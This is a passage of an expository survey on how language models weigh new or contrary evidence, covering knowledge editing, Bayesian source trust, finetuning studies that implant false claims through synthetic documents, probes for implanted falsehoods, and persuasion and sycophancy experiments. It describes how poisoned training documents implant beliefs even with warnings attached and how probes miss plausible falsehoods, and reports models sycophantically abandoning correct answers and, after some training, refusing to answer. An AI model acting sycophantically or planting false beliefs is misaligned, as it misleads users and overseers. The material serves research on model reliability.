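| 3 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

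A model that updates one report at a time keeps only two numbers, its trust in the source and its belief in the claim. Each report lowers its trust, so the next report has less effect, and its belief never rises much above 0.14. A model that weighs all the reports together also takes into account that the source is probably reliable if the claim is true. A source that was guessing would have only about a one in a thousand chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row, so its consistency eventually restores the model's trust.

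Merdes and colleagues regard the joint calculation as the correct Bayesian one, but they doubt that real agents can carry it out, because an agent would have to remember every report and recompute everything from the starting values. A screen would likewise have to store each refused edit with its sender. The joint calculation also doesn't protect against deliberate repetition. It assumes that an unreliable source guesses afresh each time, so a liar who sends the same falsehood ten times would end up with a trust of 0.93.

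### The case for this kind of trust

Two formal models of this reasoning dominate the literature, one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann and the other by Erik Olsson. In Bovens and Hartmann's, a reliable source never errs and an unreliable one answers at random. This is harsher than the example above, because a single report of the 0.01 claim would cut trust from 0.80 to 0.07. If the model weighs reports together, two conflicting answers to the same question prove that the source is unreliable. A gazette that correctly gave 63 provinces in June and 34 in July would lose all trust unless the claims carried dates.

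Olsson's model spreads trust over every degree of reliability, from a source that is always right to one that is always wrong. This lets it represent a systematic liar, but it can also make honest testimony count against the claim it supports. Suppose a model begins with an average trust of two thirds, spread so that higher reliability is more likely, and receives the 0.01 claim repeatedly from one source. The first two reports raise the claim's probability to 0.020 and cut the average trust to 0.41. Because that is below one half, the model now treats the source as wrong more often than right, so the third report lowers the claim's probability to 0.014.

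There are still good reasons to judge a source by what it says. Merdes and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a distant acquaintance claim online that vaccines cause autism. It seems reasonable for this person to trust the acquaintance less, and there may be no track record to consult. Merdes and colleagues also cite experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that lay people use something like this strategy in simple scenarios.

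The arithmetic is also sound if the prior is accurate. If claims like the one in the example are true only 1% of the time, a single report from this source is true about 4% of the time, and suspicion is usually justified. But a model's priors are least accurate on the claims that people choose to correct.

### What the simulations found

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested the strategy on simulated agents. Each agent received ten reports from one source about whether a hypothesis was true. The source's actual accuracy and the share of cases in which the hypothesis was true each ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. The researchers ran each combination 1,000 times. One kind of agent revised its trust after every report, using Olsson's model. A second kept its trust at 0.66, and a third knew the source's actual accuracy.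 The score was the squared difference between the agent's final belief and the truth.

Agents that began with no opinion about the hypothesis were about equally accurate whether or not they revised their trust in the source, though those that revised it were slightly less accurate when the source was good. Neither group could learn that a source was usually wrong, because both began with some trust and took consistent false reports as confirmation. Merdes and colleagues later ran the same test on a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model and got nearly identical results.

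In some conditions, agents that started with the true frequency of the hypothesis as their prior estimated the source's reliability more accurately, especially when the hypothesis was nearly always true or nearly always false. But with such extreme priors, they relied so heavily on their expectations that they would "virtually ignore the data". When the source was also highly accurate, agents using Olsson's model did worse than those with fixed trust. A surprising truth presents a language model with the same combination of an improbable claim and a good source. The simulated agents at least had correct priors, which a model with an outdated belief does not.

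Merdes (2018) reports in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the published code for these simulations, that the strategy can beat a fixed guess about reliability if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough. A screen that infers trust from content therefore works best on subjects where the model needs the fewest corrections.

Communication between agents helps at first. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) placed 50 agents in a network and gave them occasional evidence about a hypothesis that was always true. Agents who became confident enough sometimes told their neighbours what they believed. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for 50 steps each, with evidence of varying accuracy. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, communicating agents that revised their trust were closest to the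 truth after about 20 steps. Later, communicating agents with fixed trust overtook them.

The early leaders fell behind because some runs split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs. Members of each camp came to distrust the sources of contrary messages, or even to count those messages as evidence for their own side. No agent had a motive to defend an opinion, so the trust rule alone caused the split. When the evidence was highly accurate, there was no split, and the agents that revised their trust reached the truth fastest. Von Sydow and colleagues say they don't fully agree with one another on how to interpret these results, since a quick answer is sometimes worth more than a better one later.

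These idealised agents consider one yes-or-no question, and nobody built them to represent language models. They still show that errors can last without stubbornness or bad faith. For a developer, they suggest keeping the model's trust in a sender fixed until someone has checked a sample of that sender's claims against outside records. The model's errors can't distort this check because it doesn't use the model's beliefs.

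### When the model influences its own evidence

A screen might also let the model look for evidence before it decides on an edit, but this helps only if the model looks for evidence that could prove it wrong. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested whether eleven language models do this, using a game in which the player must discover a hidden rule about three numbers. On each turn, the model stated its guess and proposed three numbers to test. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, proposed one test that broke its guess for every four that fitted it, and found the rule in 11% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, proposed about two for every three and found the rule in 73%. Instructions to consider the opposite raised success rates, so the habit is at least partly correctable. The game involves new hypotheses rather than old factual beliefs, so the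 results can't be used to estimate how often a model would confirm an outdated fact.

A deployed model can also shape the evidence that later reaches it. If it keeps answering 63, some users will copy that number into articles and websites, which may become training text for its successor. Those pages would contain 63 whether or not it was still correct, so they are not independent reports. If a developer counts three of them as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 5 each, they cancel out three genuine reports of 34. The next model may then start with an even lower prior for the true figure, and a screen built on that model would require stronger evidence to accept the correction.

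Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that a loop of this kind between language models and their users entrenches existing beliefs, including false ones. In their simulations with language-model agents, beliefs converged, which shows that the loop can produce lock-in under the conditions they chose. They also analysed records of real conversations with GPT models and found that the diversity of ideas fell suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits their hypothesis, but a new release can also change who uses a model and what they use it for. A fall in diversity also doesn't show that the surviving beliefs are false, or that the loop made any particular error last longer.

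## Experiments that train new facts into a model

Researchers can measure how firmly a belief is fixed in a language model by training the model on documents that contradict it. Training moves the weights towards whatever the documents contain, with no rule for refusing any of it. If the same amount of training implants some claims less firmly than others, the difference comes from the claims and from what the model had already learned. The claims that are hardest to train in should be roughly the ones that a plausibility screen would refuse.

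### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four classes by expected difficulty.

| Class | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime in December 2024 failed | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
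| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony can fly at over 80 miles an hour | Basic science or history |

For each claim, the researchers used a detailed account of a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. Kansas voters actually rejected the amendment, but in the account it passed by 52% to 48% because of high turnout in rural counties, and a six-week abortion ban followed.

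The team compared three ways of getting a claim into the model. For prompting, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 sets of instructions meant to convince Llama of the claim, and the researchers kept the most effective set. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so it served mainly as a comparison. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which searches for a layer that holds the old fact and alters that layer so that the subject leads to the new object. AlphaEdit handles only short statements about a subject and an object, so they split each account into single sentences.

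Synthetic document finetuning took more work. The pipeline extended one that Anthropic had described on its Alignment Science blog in April 2025. A language model listed kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each kind, and then wrote, criticised and revised the documents. The researchers mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with as many ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic one. Without these precautions, the finetuned model tended to bring up the claim where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio could mention it to someone asking about careers in healthcare policy.

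### Using a claim as well as repeating it

A model can repeat a sentence without drawing any conclusions from it, so Slocum and colleagues used three indirect tests of each claim. One of the egregious claims was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another model then judged whether each answer fitted the true temperature or the false one.

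Prompted and finetuned models both used most of the claims in these tests, but they used the egregious ones less reliably. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a claim and left the rest unchanged. Finetuning could also change distantly related beliefs. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The claims also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every training document was in English.

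When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single account, the model answered direct questions about as well but did much worse on the indirect tests.

An accepted edit can therefore affect answers that never mention it, and a rejected one probably can too. If a screen blocks the edit to Vietnam's number of provinces, the model still answers 63 when asked directly, and still uses 63 in any budget, map or travel plan that depends on the number.

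### Claims under pressure

Slocum and colleagues then tried to talk the models out of the claims. They told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that took the claim as true. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

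Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models finetuned on synthetic documents usually kept it, except for some of the egregious claims. Developers can also train a model to resist persuasion, but here the resistance came from the documents alone.

The models tended to accept the egregious claims in some settings and reject them in others. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When shown the true and false accounts side by side and asked to choose, the models mostly rejected the egregious claims.

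Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it produce up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between the falsehood and the truth partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

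Plausible false claims became at least as entrenched in larger models as in smaller ones, in families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Slocum and colleagues caution that the technique may work differently on more capable ones.

### What the prior predicts

A claim's log-probability before training had a correlation of about 0.77 (r² of about 0.6) with how well the claim took hold, which is high for such a simple measure.

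The correlation would probably be lower for the edits a developer normally receives. Slocum and colleagues chose claims ranging from likely to absurd, and a wide range tends to strengthen a correlation. Most proposed edits would fall within a narrower range, where differences in log-probability are smaller and other influences matter more. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also notes the broad pattern that implanting sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible.

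Claims with a low prior also took more documents to implant. The team trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The false claims typically began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, and additional documents helped most with the egregious ones. One egregious claim was that programmers routinely skip any code below a comment reading "ignore below". With 40,000 different documents, the model's answers to open questions reflected the claim 80% of the time. When the researchers repeated only 2,000 documents for the same amount of training, the figure fell to 50%. The same change reduced the figure only slightly for the more plausible claims.

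The cost was still low. Generating 40,000 documents took about $80 with one model and $16 with a cheaper one.

Unlike a screen with a fixed threshold, this kind of resistance eventually yields to enough documents, even if they repeat each other without adding evidence. All 40,000 documents came from one pipeline and one invented account, so a Bayesian would count them as one source.

The screen also duplicates some of the model's existing resistance to false claims. Suppose the four classes matched the model's probabilities exactly, and a developer set the threshold to reject only the nine egregious claims. The screen would block the claims that are hardest to implant and admit the other 15, which training implants more easily and firmly. Because the researchers chose the claims, 15 out of 24 is not an estimate of how often falsehoods would pass in practice.

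### Sources and warnings in the training text

Under Bayes' theorem, a claim from a reliable source carries more weight. To find out whether the same is true in training, Slocum and colleagues produced several versions of their documents. In one, they attributed everything to well-known, credible people and institutions. In another, they used believable invented names. In a third, they removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility.

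The three versions worked about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the researchers couldn't tell which change was responsible.

Open warnings in the documents weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. The team tried three kinds: a line at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, a list of exactly which parts were untrue, and a label calling each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised that they were false, but training still implanted the claims. Training failed to implant any of the claims only when the researchers used conversations in which the model was told to pretend that the claim was true.

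These results strengthen the case for some kind of check before training, because someone who plants false documents in a model's training data, an attack called data poisoning, may not need to forge a respectable source. But a screen that scores only the claim would ignore source names and warnings, just as training does. A check that first asked the model to assess each document would use the model's ability to judge documents, which training does not use.

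Sources may still matter when training documents conflict. The experiment didn't test this, because every document supported the same claim. Slocum and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that, in such conflicts, models tend to favour the more frequent claim or the more trustworthy-looking source.

### Looking for falsehoods inside the model

A developer could try to avoid screening by accepting every edit on a trial basis and then checking the model for signs that it represents the new claim as false. One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers run the model on many statements labelled true or false and train the probe to weight the activations so that their weighted sum separates the two groups. They then apply the probe to new statements.

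Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 statements about ordinary things, such as whether a named airline was a company. When they applied it to the edited Llama 70B model, it usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except in the most egregious cases. The probe detects what the model now treats as true, so a developer can't use it to check whether the edit was correct.

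They then ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to save computation. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones by the same method, and added 20 ordinary facts that were not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. This gave the probes ample opportunity to learn any pattern that distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths.

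The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed every post-cutoff one and three of the five pre-cutoff ones. In the layer the probes examined, no simple weighting of the activations separated the missed claims from genuine knowledge. When the researchers left the 20 implanted truths out of the training set, the probes could also use traces of synthetic training to identify falsehoods. They then caught more of the pre-cutoff falsehoods, but still missed some of them and all of the post-cutoff ones.

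This means that inspecting a model after an edit, like screening the edit for plausibility beforehand, works best on claims that contradict basic knowledge and tends to miss plausible falsehoods. A developer who uses both checks therefore catches fewer falsehoods than their separate detection rates suggest.

A probe could also mistake surprising truths for falsehoods, as a screen can. Slocum and colleagues examined one of the stricter probes and found that two of the features that pushed it towards "true" responded to normal, traditional or cautious things. One of these also responded to majority social traits, such as being cisgender. They suspect the cause is the synthetic documents, which use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. They also point out that a difference in activations doesn't prove disbelief. A developer who used such a probe to vet edits might reject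 a true claim because the documents about it called it unexpected.

### Edits that a model takes back

The finding that longer reasoning hardly affects implanted claims seems to conflict with *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, by Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues. They also edited Qwen3-32B but found that reasoning could undo about half of an edit's effect.

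They gave the model a news-style story about each new fact and had it generate questions that required the fact as one step of reasoning, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A copy of the model answered these questions with the story in its prompt. The model being trained learned to imitate those answers, mostly without the story in its own prompt.

The team edited two kinds of fact into the models. The realistic set contained 38 changes of the kind that happen every year, such as a new prime minister or chief executive, with invented people in the posts. The counterfactual set contained 341 edits that replaced well-known facts with unrelated ones, even after the team had removed many of the most illogical edits. For models trained only on final answers, the table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions that depend on the edited facts.

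| Model and type of edit | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, realistic | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, counterfactual | 89.0 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, realistic | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, counterfactual | 84.8 | 78.3 |

The counterfactual questions could require up to four edited facts, so the rows aren't directly comparable, and the change within each row is more informative. One edit was that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American heir who died in 1947, married Vishal Bhardwaj, an Indian film director born in 1965. Qwen3 retrieved the marriage while reasoning but then rejected it as fictional. Llama produces much shorter chains of reasoning, which Gao and colleagues think gives it fewer chances to detect the conflict.

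Qwen3 was right about the marriage, and a developer would want a screen to recheck claims in this way. But the same behaviour would undo the correction of a real error if the correction looked just as strange.

Gao and colleagues removed most of the effect by training Qwen3 on written reasoning as well as final answers, which raised its accuracy on the counterfactual questions from 43.6% to 83.0%. The amount of training may also explain why their result differs from Slocum and colleagues' result. They used about 30 training questions for each counterfactual fact, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim. The two teams also implanted different claims, so the comparison is only suggestive.

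A model can also revert to its old answer when the new claim is plausible. After AlphaEdit had inserted the realistic facts, Qwen3 answered 96.5% of direct questions about them correctly when it replied immediately, but only 17.5% when it reasoned first. A claim about a new chief executive is easy to believe, so the model probably reverted because AlphaEdit changed too little of what it knew.

When Gao and colleagues repeated the training with one-line facts instead of stories, the model's accuracy on questions that depended on the realistic facts was 0.7%, compared with 89.8% with stories. The copy of the model that supplied the reasoning now produced text that cast doubt on the facts, in one case writing that "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge, I have to go with it". The model trained on this reasoning learned to assume each fact only for a single question.

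Ordinary updates can therefore be very hard to train into a model when they are presented as bare assertions, the form that Hase and colleagues criticised. A screen's results might also depend on whether the fact comes with context. The model could give "Vietnam has 34 provinces" a very low probability by itself and a much higher one after a paragraph about the National Assembly's vote. The developer would have to decide which probability to compare with the threshold.

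### Why false edits may exaggerate the resistance

Counterfactual edits conflict with much of what a model knows besides the fact they replace. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that moves the United Kingdom to Oceania. The question of who is likely to win the 2028 European Football Championship then has no consistent answer, because the model's knowledge of European football still includes the British teams.

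They estimated how common this problem is by counting the Wikipedia articles in which a fact's subject and object appear together. In the counterfactual collection from which Gao and colleagues took their edits, 38% of the original subject-object pairs appeared together in at least 1,000 articles. When Zheng and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on edits to such well-established facts, it answered 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly.

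As an alternative, Zheng and colleagues created a set of fictional but realistic events for the years 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. Only 0.4% of its pairs were as well established. These events contradict little that a model has learned, yet they were hard to teach. After 542 facts were inserted, two simpler finetuning methods reached 12% accuracy. The team's own method, which combined synthetic news articles with pairs of good and bad answers, reached 74% on Llama 3.1 8B. The bad answers included outdated facts and needless refusals. A model may therefore fail to learn a new fact more because of the training method than because the fact conflicts with what it has already learned.

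The Vietnamese reform falls between the two kinds of edit. It changes a figure that appears in many documents, but it fits what the model has learned about how governments sometimes redraw boundaries. It would therefore probably be easier to train into a model than the claim that the United Kingdom is in Oceania. A screen that scored the figure alone would miss this difference.

### From false claims to surprising truths

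These experiments implanted mostly false or fictional claims, so they can't show how many truths a screen would reject. They do show that models resist content that is implausible to them, which by definition includes surprising truths. A surprising truth may still be easier to implant than a falsehood with the same prior, because it fits with other facts about the world, some of which the model already knows. But the false claims had thousands of documents written to support them, whereas a real discovery might have only one paper and a few news reports when a developer first submits it.

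The 20 true facts in the probe experiment come closest to a direct test, but Slocum and colleagues used them to check that the probes weren't merely detecting synthetic text. They don't report matching the true facts to the false ones for prior plausibility, or comparing how firmly the model adopted each group.

The study's post-cutoff claims would be a good starting point for a matched test, because they are plausible denials of surprising events that really happened. The unedited model's answers often agreed with these denials, so part of the apparent success on these claims did not come from training. The unedited model also declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, saying that they came after its cutoff. Finetuning reduced that share to 20%, and the published scores leave out the refusals.

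A researcher could reverse this experiment by training one copy of the model on the fall of the Assad regime and another on the invented failed uprising, using the same number of documents for each. Comparing the two copies would show how much harder the surprising truth is to implant than the plausible falsehood. To separate the effects of truth and plausibility, the researcher would also need pairs of true and false claims with equal log-probabilities.

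Measuring how often a screen rejects true edits doesn't require any training. A developer can collect true statements about events after the model's cutoff, along with corrections of the model's known errors, and record the log-probability the model assigns to each. The share below the screen's threshold is the false rejection rate for that sample. How well it predicts the rate in use depends on how closely the sample resembles the edits people will propose.

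## Experiments that present a model with contrary evidence

Researchers can also test a model's resistance to new information by putting a contrary claim in the prompt, which takes less compute than editing the weights. They can make the claim true in some cases and false in others. Keeping a wrong answer after being shown the right one corresponds to a false rejection, and giving up a right answer for a wrong one corresponds to a false acceptance. Researchers can therefore count both errors in one experiment and check whether a remedy for one makes the other worse.

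### Training a model to resist persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) studied this trade-off in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, debate trivia questions. At each turn they generated several alternative replies and scored each by how many correct answers it contained or led to later. They then trained models on pairs of better and worse replies to the same message. Some models were trained only to resist wrong claims, some only to accept right ones, and some on an equal mix, which they call persuasion-balanced training.

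They then ran two tests. In one, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds. In the other, the model had already committed to an answer when another speaker proposed a different one, which was correct in exactly half the cases. The table gives average percentages for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Overall accuracy, second test |
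|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accept only | 85.8 | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resist only | 15.1 | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Balanced | 22.7 | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

A developer who measured only resistance to misinformation would pick the resist-only model, even though it ended up with the right answer after only about one correction in seven. On the second test, it was also no better than the untrained model at keeping right answers. Its results varied widely between training runs, and in some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions. The trade-off is clearer in the smaller models. After resist-only training, Llama 3.1 8B kept right answers 55% of the time, up from 27%, but accepted 19% of corrections, down from 59%.

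Balanced training improved both rates, so a model can learn to resist falsehoods without becoming worse at accepting corrections. But the 70B model still failed to adopt 31% of the right answers it was given, on trivia questions much like those used in training.

### How the balanced model decides

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied what made a balanced model switch answers. They took conversations in which the 8B version either kept its answer or adopted the other speaker's, and tried to predict its choice from six features: the model's probability for its own answer, its probability for the proposed answer, how much its answers varied when it was asked repeatedly, how confident each of the two speakers sounded, and whether the proposed answer was correct. Together, they predicted about 96% of the choices. The two probabilities alone did almost as well, and none of the other features was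 significant.

The model had in effect learned a plausibility screen. It switched answers when it assigned a high probability to the proposed answer and a low probability to its current one. Unlike a fixed threshold, this rule compares two answers, so it can accept an improbable claim if the model's current answer is even less probable.

The rule worked because the model's probabilities were usually right about trivia. Even when the model failed to produce the correct answer, it could often identify it as the more likely of two answers. When the model's probabilities are wrong, the same rule keeps the error in place, as it would with the outdated number of Vietnamese provinces. More training on trivia would not help, because it would teach the model to rely on the same probabilities.

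The regression can't show how often this happens. The likelier answer was usually correct in the test data, so there are few cases in which to separate the effect of likelihood from that of correctness. A better test would use only questions on which the model gives the truth a lower probability than its own answer, such as questions about events after its training cutoff. Any test based on conversation is also limited because a model may express agreement without being persuaded, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out.

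### An explicit rule tested in both directions

Earlier the same year, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. Each question came with a document containing the answer, and the researchers altered that answer by varying amounts. The further the document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it.

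The reference source for one question gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted documents that listed the correct 30 mg or a dangerous overdose of 45 mg, but kept its own answer when they listed 3, 12 or 300 mg.

These models mostly erred by accepting wrong documents. GPT-4o followed a wrong document 61% of the time when its own answer was right, but kept its own wrong answer only 4% of the time when the document was right. It readily accepted facts on which it had no firm view. Its accuracy on news questions rose from 9% to 97% when it was given the correct article.

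Wu and colleagues then added a rule that comes close to an explicit screen. It ranked the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, each against other answers of the same kind. If the answer without the document ranked higher, the rule ignored the document. The last column is calculated here from the other two and treats both errors as equally harmful.

| Model | Wrongly followed the document (%) | Wrongly kept its own answer (%) | Share of conflicting documents that must be wrong for the rule to help |
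|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.4 → 10.7 | 2.1 → 8.5 | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3 → 11.0 | 2.8 → 14.7 | 37% |
| Llama 3 | 26.4 → 11.1 | 2.1 → 18.8 | 52% |

GPT-4o's starting rates here are half those above, apparently because Wu and colleagues divided by the combined number of cases for both kinds of conflict. This difference doesn't affect the last column.

The rule raised accuracy for all three models, and for GPT-4o it did much better than restoring the model's own answers at random. But Wu and colleagues deliberately included more errors than a real document collection would contain. A carefully edited news feed would probably have a share of errors below all three break-even points, so the rule would do more harm than good there. The rule's downside was also largest for the weakest model, as one would expect if that model's probabilities are the least reliable.

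### Newer models and more convincing documents

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, repeated this kind of test on models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in late 2025. They first established a model's existing answer to a question, for example that a boulder had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. They then gave the model a passage that supported that answer, contradicted it plausibly (Mars's gravity made the grooves), or contradicted it absurdly (a dance party made them).

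When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible ones. When told to rely on the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Plausibility therefore influenced the answers even when the instructions made it irrelevant. The scores measure whether the model used the source it was told to use, not whether its answers were true, because many of the questions had more than one defensible answer.

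Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a model is more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appears anywhere in the text it receives. Reports of a change usually mention what was true before. A news story saying that Vietnam has cut its provinces from 63 to 34 might therefore be less likely to change a model's answer than one that mentions only 34.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether models tell the user when a document contradicts the answer they would normally give. It used 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Chinese models all normally answered correctly. Another model wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer, and the researchers included it in a request, such as one to draft an official leaflet. Nearly all the replies flagged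 the problem when the document was among the least plausible, but only about a quarter did when it was among the most plausible.

Flagging a claim is a milder response than refusing it, since the user can check the claim and a surprising truth isn't lost. But like a screen, flagging misses falsehoods that look reasonable. Luo and colleagues also saw models rate a document as fully plausible when asked directly and then object to it when asked to use it, another sign that a screen's result depends on how it measures plausibility. Their design measures how often models accept falsehoods but not how often they reject surprising truths, because the models already knew the answers and every document that contradicted them was false.

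Ideally, a model would resist contrary evidence less when the fact is of a kind that can change. Two earlier benchmarks gave opposite results on whether models do this, and Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*. Llama 2 Chat adopted the new answer for 52% of changeable facts and 39% of fixed ones on the MuLan benchmark, but for 27% and 44% on DynamicQA. MuLan's classification seems more trustworthy, because DynamicQA identifies changeable facts by counting Wikipedia edits, which may only be corrections. But MuLan's pattern disappeared in two of the three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Dey and colleagues conclude that the question is still open.

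### Resisting pressure while accepting corrections

Developers have a separate reason to make models more stubborn. Many models are sycophantic: they give up correct answers to agree with a user. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that after the usual remedy, finetuning against sycophancy, models accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections, depending on the model. With the paper's own method, which also trains the model's reasoning, models accepted 65% to 80%.

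Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested separately how models respond to bare disagreement and to evidence. They told a model they thought a wrong answer was right if it had answered correctly, and gave it a reference note supporting the truth if it had answered wrongly. They then trained four open models of 3 to 8 billion weights to resist bare disagreement. On a fact-checking dataset, this training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in by 33 points, but it also lowered the model's rate of correcting its errors in response to evidence by 54 points.

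Training on both goals together helped less than Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' results suggest. In seven of sixteen combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities still didn't improve together. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why they are hard to separate. They also found that before any training, all four models corrected fewer errors when the note's content was presented as the user's own opinion. The models therefore respond to how a claim is presented, which isn't the same as estimating how reliable its source is.

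Part of the trade-off may come from cutting the model's reply short. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. If c is the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, objecting raises accuracy whenever the model's initial accuracy is below

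> c / (c + k)

With long replies this comes to 76% for Qwen3-4B, which had started at 66%, so the objection helped.

This suggests that a screen should let the model reason before it scores an edit, at least when the edit corrects a mistake in reasoning. The result is less encouraging for edits that report news. Lee's objection contained no information, so the model could repair only errors it could find by itself, and it can't get 34 by reasoning about text that gives the figure as 63.

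### Overreaction to a single surprise

Some experiments have found that models can also give contrary evidence too much weight. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave people and Llama 3.1 70B short accounts of sports tournaments and asked how strong the athletes were. When an athlete who had looked fast lost once to a slower one, the model often rated the two as equal or ranked the slower one higher, even though the other results suggested otherwise. People changed their estimates less. Wong and colleagues call this analysis tentative, and it relies on reading individual answers about invented athletes.

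In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured overreaction more carefully and on stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model received a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug lowers a certain gene's activity in a line of cancer cells. It then received up to sixteen real experimental results, one at a time, and gave a new probability for the hypothesis after each.

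The researchers converted each change into log-odds, the scale used in the logarithmic form of Bayes' theorem, and compared it with how often the hypotheses were supported. A slope of 1 means that the changes were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they were too large. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a result that led the model to multiply the odds by 100 should have multiplied them by only 10. The models overreacted, but training a smaller model with a score that rewards accurate probabilities brought its slope closest to 1.

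The same model can overreact to new evidence under some conditions and resist it under others. The athletes were fictional and the biological results very specific, so the models had little memorised knowledge to weigh against the new evidence. The quality of the evidence also matters. In one early study, models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time, while in another they followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes this difference to evidence quality, because the first study merely swapped names in a passage and the second used fluent passages written to support the new answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, likewise found that models gain confidence from true evidence much as a Bayesian would, but depart from Bayesian reasoning with other kinds of evidence.

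A plausibility screen would prevent some overreactions by keeping out isolated odd results. But ignoring good evidence would count as the opposite error under Igoe and colleagues' measure.

### Getting a model to look for contrary evidence

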